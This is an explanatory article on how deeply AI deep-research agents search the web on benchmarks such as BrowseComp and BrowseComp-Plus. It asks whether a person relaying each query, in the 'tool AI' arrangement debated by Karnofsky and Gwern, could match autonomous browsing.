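# How deeply AI research agents search the web, and whether a person could run their searches instead

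## What does it mean for a person to run an AI's searches, and why would search depth matter?

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web repeatedly, on its own, to answer a hard question or write a report. It sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and continues until it can settle on an answer. OpenAI and Google have both launched products that work this way.

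Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*, describe how search has developed. Keyword search engines return a list of links for the reader to sift. Chatbots answer from what they learned in training, so they miss recent events. In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents once and the model writes from them. Agents instead alternate between searching and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect agents to become the dominant way of looking for information, and list as one advantage that people no longer have to do the laborious search steps themselves.

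By contrast, people arguing about the dangers of powerful AI have, since at least 2011, discussed systems that only inform and advise, leaving every action to a human. These systems are usually called "tool AI" or "oracles". A web search is a small action, but on a strict reading of the proposal, a person should perform it by typing in what the AI suggests. Whether this would slow the research depends on how agents search. A person can run the searches for an agent that looks up two things and then answers, but would hold up one that makes dozens of searches, each prompted by the last.

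### How an agent searches

Deep-research agents extend a pattern set out in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* prompted a Google language model to alternate between writing down a thought, taking an action and reading the outcome. For question answering, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. A search returned the entry's first five sentences or, if the entry didn't exist, five similar titles. In its thoughts, the model split the question into parts, pulled a fact out of a page, or proposed another search when one had failed. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it influences later steps because it stays in the text that the model reads.

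One cycle of a present-day agent runs like this. The model reads the question and reasons about what it would need to know. It writes a query. The retriever, meaning the search engine or model that returns documents for a query, sends back its results. A small program adds those results to everything the model has already read and written. The model then goes over the whole of it and either writes another query or answers. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, express this as a rule in which each step is a draw from a distribution that depends on the full history. Setting aside the model's written reasoning, the rule for the query at step t is

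qₜ = f(Q, q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

where Q is the question, each q is an earlier query and each r is what that query returned. The function f is partly random, and it carries whatever the model learned in training. Everything else that can influence the next query stands inside the brackets.

The answer to one question in Liu and Zhu's study is a bird, and the question identifies a state through indirect clues: the height rank of a building in its capital, its population growth, the year its governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6, one of the six models in the study, tested the clues against candidate states and capitals (Austin, Olympia, Sacramento, Phoenix and others) and arrived at Idaho and the Mountain Bluebird. GLM 5.1, another of the six, took the border clue to allow a foreign answer, settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away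 whatever did not fit.

Answering the other question requires identifying someone who wrote a 2020 article and was interviewed by the co-creator of an audio work. GLM 5.1 succeeded here by adding and dropping search terms until it found the interviewer and then the author. Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at the subject matter and never found the author. A person could have listed American states before searching for anything, but they couldn't have written a query containing the interviewer's name until they found it through a search or happened to remember it.

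A search call is one query sent to a search engine; opening a page is a separate call. In Liu and Zhu's set-up, a search call returned five results, each with a snippet of up to 512 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word), and a second tool fetched the full text of a chosen document. A turn is one cycle in which the model reasons, makes one or more calls and receives the results. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns on one task. The browsing budget is the limit on turns or calls, which Liu and Zhu set at 128 turns and 150 minutes. Agents often use much less than the limit, and some trajectories end without an answer because the accumulated text exceeds what the model can read.

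Sequential depth is the number of successive rounds in which the agent chooses queries after seeing earlier results. It can be much smaller than the number of queries, because some models send several in one turn. Two of Liu and Zhu's agents differed by a factor of 1.6 in queries per question and by a factor of 3.0 in turns. Depth reflects only what the agent did, so an agent that sends its queries one at a time has a depth equal to its query count, even if sending them all together would have worked just as well.

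### Three ways to divide the work

In autonomous browsing a program runs the whole loop, and the person asks the question and reads the answer.

In a stepwise relay, the AI suggests a query q, a person runs it in their browser and pastes back the result r, and the AI suggests the next query. The AI still chooses queries by the rule f, with the same inputs, and only the way it gets each result has changed. The person also has to open pages when the AI asks for them, since a search snippet does not always contain enough to answer the question.

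In the third arrangement the AI writes a query batch, a set of queries composed together before any result is in, and a person runs the lot. Each query in the batch then follows the rule

qᵢ = gᵢ(Q)

and every r has dropped out of the brackets. This is roughly what people get when they ask a chatbot for good search terms. The model can draw on all it knows about the subject, can cover several readings of the question and can list thirty candidates, but it cannot react.

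The arrangements differ greatly in how many exchanges they require between the person and the AI. If an agent would have sent N queries over D rounds, a relay that passes on one query at a time takes N exchanges. If the AI may suggest several queries at once, as some models do when they browse alone, the number falls to D. A batch takes one exchange, whatever N is.

### The tests: BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

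Much of the evidence on how agents search comes from two related sets of questions. One is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2025. Each asks for a fact that is hard to find but has a short answer that a grader can easily check, and they aimed for questions that would be too hard for people as well as models. Agents search the live web for the answers, which is realistic but makes their failures hard to explain. Pages change, outsiders can't inspect commercial search engines, and a wrong answer may be due to the agent's queries or to the engine.

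Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, paired BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of documents. They needed pages that prove each answer, which BrowseComp does not list, so they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting every clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and another 137 were excluded because at least one cited page did not exist or would not load. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. For each question, an annotator marked the passage that justified each clue and decided whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question. If they would not, the annotator searched for at least another 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

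The annotators labeled two kinds of documents. Evidence documents support some part of the question, and gold documents contain or imply the answer. For example, a list of a researcher's seven publications implies the answer "seven". The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which are gold. With these labels, one can compute evidence recall, the share of the evidence documents that an agent's searches returned, and so distinguish an agent that never found the material from one that found it and reasoned badly. Chen and colleagues also report the average number of search calls and the agent's accuracy. To measure accuracy, they use another model to compare the agent's answer with the correct one.

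Distractors make up most of the rest of the collection. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries, sent those to a Google search service, and kept up to 100 results for each. After they added the evidence documents and removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents. The seven queries were written from the question alone, which makes them a query batch, so the collection contains many misleading pages of the kind a batch turns up. It probably contains fewer that match the narrower queries an agent writes later, once it has a name or a date to work with, whereas the open web has plenty of those too. Comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus may therefore make adaptive searching look somewhat better than it would on the open web.

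To check whether the size of the collection distorts results, Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.77 million documents. With the strongest retriever, the accuracy of one agent, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.36% to 7.11%, but their overall ranking of systems did not change. The two agents in that check averaged fewer than two searches per question, so it provides little evidence about runs with many searches.

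The test does show that correct answers depend almost entirely on finding the documents. *CORE* (2026), which describes a search tool and a way of managing an agent's working text, reports that the Tongyi-DeepResearch model answers only 4.58% of the questions correctly with no retrieved evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the marked documents, it answered 93.49% correctly. The gap doesn't measure one model's gain from searching, but it is so wide that the difference in models matters little. Searching once with the entire question as the query doesn't close the gap. The best retriever found 14.5% of the evidence documents in its first five results and 47.7% in its first hundred. A model can write better queries than that before seeing any results, so one round of searching can do at least this well.

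Both tests use questions with one short answer, and an agent can stop once it finds that answer. An agent that surveys a field for a report has no such stopping point, so BrowseComp results apply only loosely to that work.

### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed an early form of the tool idea while questioning the programmer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the safety of powerful AI. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a two-line program that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. Tallinn thought this was unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what to do and then does it, and the two programs together would be an agent. Karnofsky replied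 that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting.

Hooking a language model up to web search has proved to be both. The program that turns the model into a search agent is very close to Tallinn's master program. It is a short loop that sends the queries the model writes.

Karnofsky set out the standard version of the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. A forum user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably do and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate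 calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, so they can still choose between a tool and an agent. He thought the tool would be far safer because it would have no aims of its own and no reason to mislead anyone. He also distinguished the tool from the oracle the Institute discussed, which he took to be an agent with goals whose makers confine it to answering questions.

The weak point is D, the data. Critics had already objected that a system which needs data to score its options must collect some, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool takes its data as given and, if more would help, displays what it suggests collecting and why, which makes the process a stepwise relay. He then made two concessions. The tool might have a fixed set of safe, simple actions for gathering data, such as calls to Google's API, and people could stop reviewing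 particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A rule that a person must run every search is therefore stricter than his proposal.

The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence, which have different consequences for search.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can gain from speeding up one part. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/h. Gwern gives the example of a person overseeing a trading algorithm. If that person causes half the delay, speeding up the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. As the machine's steps get faster, h rises, and so does the pressure to remove the person. People also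 introduce errors: Gwern says that from around 2007, wins in "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He says regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to persist.

Gwern has a good case on adoption. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern's forecast was winning, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. This is evidence of what people want to build and buy, but it doesn't show whether the agents' answers are any better.

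As part of an argument about intelligence, Gwern points out that a learner does better when it can choose its own data. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. In the simplest theoretical case, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

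Basing each query on earlier answers can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a boundary lies somewhere on a line of length one, each query tells you which side of a chosen point it is on, and you want to locate it to within a thousandth. If you must choose all the points in advance, you need 999, evenly spaced. If you can choose each point after seeing the last answer, you can halve the interval every time and need only 10. With two rounds, you can do it with 62: 31 points to find the right thirty-second of the line, then 31 more within it. Much of the saving therefore comes with the second round. Web searches are less predictable, since one result may contain a name that answers the whole question and ten may contain nothing useful. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

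This argument is strong against the query batch, where the AI must choose all its queries before it sees any results. It is much weaker against the relay, where a person runs each query as the AI chooses it, because the AI still decides what data to look for.

### What the "superset" proof leaves open

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool when other actions don't help and do better when they do. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern notes that a reader could accept this argument and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

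For web search, an ideal relay would do as well as the agent. Suppose that a person runs every query the AI suggests, uses the same retriever as the agent, and returns every result complete. At the first step the relay and the agent have only the question, so they choose q₁ in the same way, and the retriever returns the same r₁. The rule for q₂ then has the same inputs in both cases, so the AI chooses q₂ in the same way, and so on to the answer. Because the model samples its words, two runs will differ in detail, but the probability of each possible trajectory is the same, and so is the expected accuracy. This is consistent with the superset proof, which shows only that the agent does no worse than the relay. Any actual difference between them has to come from a condition that fails in practice.

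The most likely failure is that the person stops early, whereas an agent will send its fortieth query as readily as its first. If the person loses patience after k rounds, the relay is equivalent to an agent with a budget of k rounds, and it misses whatever the agent would have gained from later rounds.

Delay can itself cause problems, because search results on the live web may change between a question asked in the morning and its last query in the afternoon. This may matter for topics in the news, though it hardly matters for most questions.

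Information can also be lost when a person passes search results to the AI. Five snippets of 512 tokens come to as many as 2,560 tokens, or close to two thousand words, for one search call, and few people will copy all of that thirty times. They will paste in the result that looks relevant, or summarise. The AI then works from the person's reading of r instead of r itself, and may never see a name in the last line of the fourth snippet that would have prompted the next query. If the person opens a fresh conversation halfway through, the model also loses its earlier reasoning, which Liu and Zhu's full version of the rule includes in the history. Transfers can also fail when no person is involved. In Liu and Zhu's experiments, one agent packaged its queries as a list where the search tool accepted only a single string, and about one in nine of its intended searches never reached the retriever.

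A person who knows the field may also notice that a query rests on a misreading, as in the case of the Indian bird, and say so before the AI builds on it. The equivalence argument assumes that the person only passes queries and results back and forth, so a person who does more could make the relay more accurate than the agent. Gwern might reply that the agent could consult the same person, but stopping to do so would lose some of its speed advantage.

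### The four premises

The case that search depth makes autonomous browsing hard to replace needs four things to be true:

1. Agents make many searches on a single task.
2. Their accuracy depends on those searches.
3. Later queries need the results of earlier ones.
4. Each round that passes through a person costs enough to matter.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and the better arrangement then depends on which one it is. For example, if agents made only a handful of searches, a person could easily run them.

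If agents make many searches but would answer about as well with fewer, the AI can suggest fewer for a person to run. Chen and colleagues associate more exhaustive searching with better results, but Liu and Zhu find that search effort and answer quality are only weakly aligned across their six agents. Comparing agents isn't enough to show whether more searching helps, because a stronger model may both search more and reason better, while a struggling one may keep searching because it hasn't found the answer. Varying a single agent's search budget is a better test.

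If later queries didn't depend on earlier results, the person could run them all as one batch, in a single trip. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) reports that one-shot baselines fall short on difficult questions, where the agent has to revise its search as evidence accumulates. That supports the view that later queries need earlier results, though thirty well-chosen queries sent together would be a stronger baseline than a single retrieval. The two questions from Liu and Zhu suggest that this need varies, since a sweep through American states requires little feedback while a chain from interviewer to author requires a good deal.

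If human rounds take little enough effort, relaying the searches through a person loses nothing important, since accurate copying yields the agent's own answers. How much effort is acceptable depends on the question. An hour of copying and pasting is absurd for a pub-quiz question but trivial for one that would otherwise take a company's analyst a week.

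## How many searches do deep-research agents make on one task?

On the hard puzzle questions in BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, most strong agents make between about ten and a hundred searches per question. Some figures are in the hundreds, but many of these are limits that developers set or averages that failed runs pull up. On less demanding work, agents usually make fewer than ten searches.

The published figures aren't all comparable, because some cover only searches while others include every tool call, such as opening a page or running code. Chen and colleagues, and Liu and Zhu, counted searches on BrowseComp-Plus. For the live web, the main source is *Search More, Think Less* (Qianben Chen, King Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares SMTL, an agent they built at the phone maker OPPO, with two rivals. The limits come from *MiroThinker* (2025) and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), in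 which the MiroMind Team describes two generations of its agent. Beyond puzzle questions, *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of a search service for agents, and *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests chat models and agents on scientific research tasks.

| System | Date | Task | Figure | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
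| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | BrowseComp-Plus | 21.7 | Mean search calls | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | Aug 2025 | BrowseComp-Plus | 10.2 | Mean search calls | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aug 2025 | BrowseComp-Plus | 6.0 | Mean search calls | Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 33 (32) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 30 (28) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
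| Kimi K2.6 | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 22 (27) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 21 (29) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 19 (22) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
| GLM 5.1 | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp-Plus | 14 (20) | Median (mean) search calls | Liu and Zhu |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 81 | Average calls of all kinds | Liu and Zhu |
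| GLM 5.1 | Aug 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | about 65 | Average calls of all kinds | Liu and Zhu |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Mar 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 75.2 | Mean turns, 1 call each | *Search More, Think Less* |
| MiroThinker v1.0 (30B) | Mar 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 206.0 | Mean turns, 1 call each | *Search More, Think Less* |
| SMTL-100 | Mar 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 60.4 | Mean turns, 3.5 calls each | *Search More, Think Less* |
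| SMTL-300 | Mar 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 150.7 | Mean turns, 3.7 calls each | *Search More, Think Less* |
| IterResearch | 2025 | BrowseComp, live web | 80.1 | Mean turns, with 2,048 allowed | Its developers |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | Nov 2025 | Any | 600 | Permitted maximum, calls of all kinds | *MiroThinker* |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | Mar 2026 | BrowseComp, live web | 300 | Permitted maximum, turns per attempt | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
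| Agents using DeepResearchGym | Jun–Dec 2025 | Mixed | about 3.6 | Mean searches per session | Ning and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 2026 | Scientific research | under 2 | Mean search calls | Tang and colleagues |

### Searches on a fixed collection

Chen and colleagues found that, with the strongest retriever, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 averaged more than twenty searches per question, while GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two Gemini models averaged between six and just over ten. They all had the same questions and search tool, so the difference comes from the models. The open-weight Qwen3-32B averaged 0.94, so it sometimes answered without searching, although it was instructed to use the tool. The closed models all date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

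Changing one setting can affect the number of searches as much as changing the model. Users of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models can choose how much the model reasons before acting. With the same retriever, the smaller model averaged 1.9 searches per task at the low setting, 13.6 at medium and 23.9 at high.

The software around the model also affects the count. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 18 searches at its high setting in Chen and colleagues' test and 32 in Liu and Zhu's a year later. Both teams used the same questions and retriever and returned the same amount of text per search. Liu and Zhu also let the model open full documents, but it opened fewer than two per question. Most of the gap must come from something else in the set-up, perhaps the instructions or the reasoning setting. A search count for "GPT-5" or "Kimi" could therefore easily be off by a factor of two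 in a different set-up.

For some of Liu and Zhu's agents, the mean number of searches per question is well above the median. GLM 5.1 made a median of 14 searches but averaged 20, because a minority of questions took far more. Kimi K2.6 had a median of 22 but made 90 searches on one question about a 2020 article's author, and still failed. Across the six agents, runs that ended in a wrong answer averaged 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches as correct ones.

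Tongyi DeepResearch does not have this gap, probably because many of its long runs ended early. It gave no answer in 38% of its runs, nearly always because the accumulated text had grown too long for the model to read. Its average of 28 searches would probably have been higher if the model could read more text.

### The live web, and where "hundreds" comes from

Agents search much more on the live web than on the fixed collection. Liu and Zhu ran four of their agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial search service. Counting both searches and opened pages, GLM 5.1 made about 65 calls per question and DeepSeek V4 Pro 81, with the other two in between. On the fixed collection, where agents opened few pages, the same count averaged about 22 for GLM 5.1 and 31 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

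The increase probably comes partly from the questions that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out and partly from the web being harder to search than a fixed collection known to hold the answers. Agents probably make two or three times as many searches on the live web as they do on BrowseComp-Plus.

Some agents average more than 100 turns per task. *Search More, Think Less* reports an average of 206 turns for the 30-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker v1.0, and 150.7 for SMTL-300, which has a limit of 300. Failed runs account for much of the SMTL figure. In tests on BrowseComp with limits from 50 to 300 turns, most successful runs finished before the limit, and their median length hardly changed as the limit rose. The median failed run used about all the turns allowed. SMTL-300 failed on 51.4% of the questions, so roughly a quarter of all its runs must have lasted about 300 turns, which accounts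 for half of its average.

SMTL's training may encourage this. Its developers excluded failed runs that reached the turn limit from reinforcement learning, so the model was not penalized for running out of turns. The developers of IterResearch, by contrast, gave larger rewards for correct answers that took fewer turns. They tested it on 200 BrowseComp questions, raising the limit in stages to 2,048 turns. The average number of turns used rose quickly until the limit reached 128, then levelled off, and was still only 80.1 when the limit was 2,048.

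An agent's limit is a poor guide to its typical use. MiroThinker v1.0 can make up to 600 tool calls on a task, compared with fewer than 100 for earlier open models, but its 30-billion-parameter version used about a third of that limit on BrowseComp. MiroThinker-1.7 can take 300 turns on a BrowseComp question. If it has no valid answer by then, it discards everything it has found and starts again, up to five times, for a maximum of 1,800 turns. The longest possible chain of dependent queries is therefore still 300 turns.

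Long runs also need a way to handle the text that accumulates. With results as long as those on BrowseComp-Plus, fifty searches would fill the 128,000 tokens that SMTL can read at once. When SMTL reaches that limit, it updates its plan and drops everything that came before. MiroThinker-1.7 keeps a record of its own reasoning and actions but only the five most recent results, and IterResearch condenses its findings into a report that it rewrites as it goes. Without such a method, an agent would reach its text limit after a few dozen searches, as Tongyi DeepResearch often did.

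### Why calls and turns diverge

For a person relaying searches, the number of turns matters more than the number of search calls, because an agent can send several queries in one turn. gpt-oss-120b, Tongyi DeepResearch and Kimi K2.6 send about one query per turn, while GLM 5.1 averages 1.87. On BrowseComp-Plus, GLM 5.1 made 20 searches in an average of 10.6 turns, and Kimi K2.6 made 27 searches in 27 turns. A person would have had more than twice as many exchanges with Kimi K2.6 as with GLM 5.1, although Kimi K2.6 made only about a third more searches.

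The gap is wider on the live web. The smaller MiroThinker v1.0 and SMTL-100 (SMTL with a 100-turn limit) both averaged a little over 200 tool calls per BrowseComp question, but MiroThinker took 206 turns to make them and SMTL-100 took 60. SMTL splits the question into subtasks before it searches, works on several at once, and revises the plan every five turns. Its developers trained it to do this using only example runs that averaged at least three tool calls per turn.

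Counting only turns can also make an agent seem to do less work than it does. SMTL-100 takes fewer turns than Tongyi DeepResearch, 60 against 75, but makes nearly three times as many calls. Multiplying SMTL-300's turns by its calls per turn gives about 560 calls per question, the highest average in the table. Some of those calls open pages, so the number of searches is lower.

### Searches outside the benchmarks

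Agents probably search less in ordinary use than they do on BrowseComp. Ning and colleagues studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service built for research on these agents. The service does not record which model sent a query or for what task, so they had to infer where each session began and ended. They assigned a query to an existing session if it came from the same IP address, was close enough in meaning to the earlier queries, and arrived within ten minutes of the last one.

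Of the 3.97 million sessions, 47.8% consisted of a single query and about 5% had more than ten. In earlier studies of people's web searches, sessions averaged 1.7 queries, and 77.6% had only one.

The 5% of sessions that went past ten queries account for up to five million requests, about a third of the total. That is what remains after subtracting the single-query sessions and the sessions of two to ten queries, which averaged about four queries each. The longest sessions would then average up to 25 queries each, close to what GPT-5 made on BrowseComp-Plus.

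Ning and colleagues also had a language model sort about 113,000 of the sessions with two to ten queries by purpose. About 89% looked for facts, 7% involved comparison or analysis, and 4% asked how to do something. All three types averaged about four queries per session, but excluding longer sessions may have hidden a difference. The types differed more in how many documents the agents requested per query, with about 8 for facts, 25 for analysis and 37 for how-to questions. Two agents that make the same number of searches may therefore have very different amounts to read, which would also matter to anyone copying the results by hand.

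These requests look more like laboratories running experiments than individuals asking questions. They came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, and one week accounted for 2.49 million of them. Ning and colleagues checked a million queries against four well-known tests and found that fewer than 0.4% closely resembled a test question. That doesn't rule out testing, because BrowseComp was not one of the four, and the narrow queries an agent sends partway through a task may not resemble the question it started with.

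Their grouping method may also split long searches. An agent that has identified an interviewer and moves on to the author might send a query so different from the last that the method counts it as a new session. The log is still good evidence that short searches are common, but it may undercount long ones.

### Which tasks are deep?

An agent may make few searches because the task is easy or because it gives up. Tang and colleagues compiled 103 scientific tasks of four kinds: finding a database entry from indirect clues, identifying a paper from a vague description, supplying missing references, and filling in a comparison table from many papers. They kept a question only if their annotators could not solve it within ten minutes using search engines. GPT-5.1 with search still averaged fewer than two searches per question. The specialised deep-research agents searched more and did better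 overall than GPT-5.1.

Tang and colleagues found that systems often stopped after a few attempts and treated the lack of an immediate match as proof that nothing existed. GPT-5.1's low count therefore shows that a chat model with a search tool may not use it much, even on a question that needs it, rather than that two searches are enough for scientific work. A person could relay searches for such a model with very little work, but the model would be a weak researcher.

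The number of links in a question also doesn't reliably predict how many searches an agent will make. When Tang and colleagues compared database questions with different numbers of links, longer chains did not consistently lower accuracy. They attribute this to agents guessing an answer from what they already know, then searching to check it. A good guess can let an agent skip most of the chain, so a question about a famous person may take two searches while a similar one about an obscure person takes fifty.

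Research reports tend to need fewer turns than the hardest puzzles. SMTL is limited to 100 turns for reports because such tasks typically finish within tens of turns. At three or four calls per turn, a report could still take a hundred calls or more. An agent writing a report can stop whenever it judges that it has enough material, whereas one stuck on a puzzle has a reason to keep going.

Agents search the most when a question is about something obscure and its clues are too indirect for the model to guess the answer but precise enough to rule out wrong ones. BrowseComp consists of such questions, and some real research is similar, such as tracing a half-remembered paper or finding the one company that fits a list of conditions. Looking up a named fact, checking a date or finding the current version of a rule usually takes one or a few searches.

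## Does accuracy rise when an agent is allowed more searches?

On BrowseComp questions, accuracy usually rises when developers take one agent and raise only the limit on how long it may keep going. For the agent with the most detailed results, accuracy went from about 5% to somewhere between 42% and 50%. Some models gain nothing from a higher limit, and in one experiment training made a model search more than ten times as much but raised its accuracy by only a few points.

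Limiting the number of searches gives the clearest evidence of whether more searching raises accuracy, because experimenters can change the limit while keeping the model, questions and tools the same. Results from changing effort settings are harder to interpret, because those settings affect how much the model reasons as well as how much it searches. Results from further training are even harder to interpret, because training changes the model itself.

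### IterResearch, from 2 turns to 2,048

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can run for 2,048 turns with never more than about 40,000 tokens in its context. An agent that kept every search result in its context would run out of space long before that.

The agent's program rebuilds this working text from scratch each round. At the start of round t, the model sees

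sₜ = (Q, Mₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

where Q is the question, Mₜ is a report of the findings so far, aₜ₋₁ is the last action and rₜ₋₁ is what that action returned. The model writes out its reasoning, a new version of the report and its next action, which may be a search, a visit to a page or a piece of Python code. The program carries out the action and discards everything except the question, the new report, the action and its result. The report therefore replaces the long list of earlier queries and results that an ordinary agent carries along. Something the agent read in round 3 can influence round 300 only if the model wrote it into the report and kept it there through every rewrite.

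One of the paper's examples asks what an adult male beetle of the family Micromalthidae will have fed on by the time it dies. In the first of two rounds, the model started with an empty report, wrote down what it needed to find out, and sent four queries to Google Scholar in a single call. In the second round, it read the results, recorded in the report that male larvae eat their mothers and that adult males do not feed, and answered "its mother".

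In the test on 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 turns to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048, and the steepest gains came between 16 and 128 turns. Going from 2 to 2,048 takes ten doublings, so the average gain per doubling of the limit was

(50.1 − 5.5) / log₂(2048 / 2) = 44.6 / 10 ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

The paper gives conflicting figures for this experiment. In its abstract, accuracy rises from 3.5% to 42.5% over the same range, or 3.9 points per doubling, and an appendix also gives 42.5% for the highest limit. On all 1,266 questions, with a limit of 256 turns, the agent scored 37.3%. The number of turns it used had nearly levelled off by then, so 42.5% is a more plausible score at the highest limit than 50.1%. Accuracy measured on a sample of 200 questions can be off by several points, but the overall rise is much too large to be chance.

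The gain looks bigger when measured against the turns the agent took. With 2,048 turns available, it took 80.1 on average, a little over five doublings from 2. Accuracy therefore rose about 8 points with each doubling of turns taken, or about 7 using the abstract's figures. This measure is more useful for a person relaying searches, who only has to work for the turns the agent takes.

The appendix also reports accuracy of 15.2% with a limit of 32 turns and 42.5% with a limit of 2,048. The agent answered nearly two thirds fewer questions correctly with the lower limit.

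A person who stopped at 32 might lose less than that. IterResearch's working text doesn't include a turn count, so the agent can't plan to use its last few turns to settle on its best guess. A person who tells the AI at the start that it has 30 searches may get a better answer than a program that cuts the agent off after 30 without warning.

The experiment also used an unusually demanding test, BrowseComp. Chen, Qiao and colleagues normally allow their agent 256 turns on BrowseComp but only 32 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The agent wrote about 376,000 tokens of reasoning and reports per question on BrowseComp, and around 30,000 on each of four other tests. Raising the limit from 128 turns to 2,048 would probably not improve accuracy on questions that the agent finishes in ten turns.

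Part of the benefit comes from IterResearch's memory, which makes the extra turns usable. Chen, Qiao and colleagues trained a conventional agent, which keeps everything in one growing text, on the same data and gave it a larger context of 64,000 tokens. It scored 25.4% on BrowseComp, about 12 points below IterResearch. Raising the turn limit alone would probably help such an agent little.

### A low limit can be worse than no searching

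In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) found the same upward trend with a weaker agent. They trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to search, click on results and open pages, and then varied the maximum number of these calls. Accuracy on both BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, rose steadily as the limit increased. It was still low, at 15.3% on the full BrowseComp set with up to 128 turns.

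QwQ-32B answers about 15% of the Chinese questions correctly from memory, without using any tools. DeepDive, the same model after it was trained to search, beat that score only when it was allowed more than 16 calls.

The likely reason is that DeepDive learned to spend a long time gathering material first, and a low limit ends the run before it can use that material. A person who expects to relay only five or ten searches may therefore be better off with an ordinary chat model than with one trained for long searches.

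### Effort settings on gpt-oss

In their BrowseComp-Plus tests, Chen and colleagues ran both gpt-oss models at every reasoning setting. These are the results with their strongest retriever:

| Model | Effort | Search calls | Evidence recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |
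| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 2.2 | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 9.6 | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 18.4 | 52.6% | 42.9% |

The smaller model made 22 more searches per question at high effort than at low effort, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. Most of that gain came between low and medium effort.

The rise in accuracy can't all be attributed to more searching, because a model that reasons for longer may also write better queries or notice that a candidate answer fails one of the clues. The models searched more as a by-product of the higher effort setting, without being told to, and the experiment has no version in which a model reasons at high effort but may search only twice.

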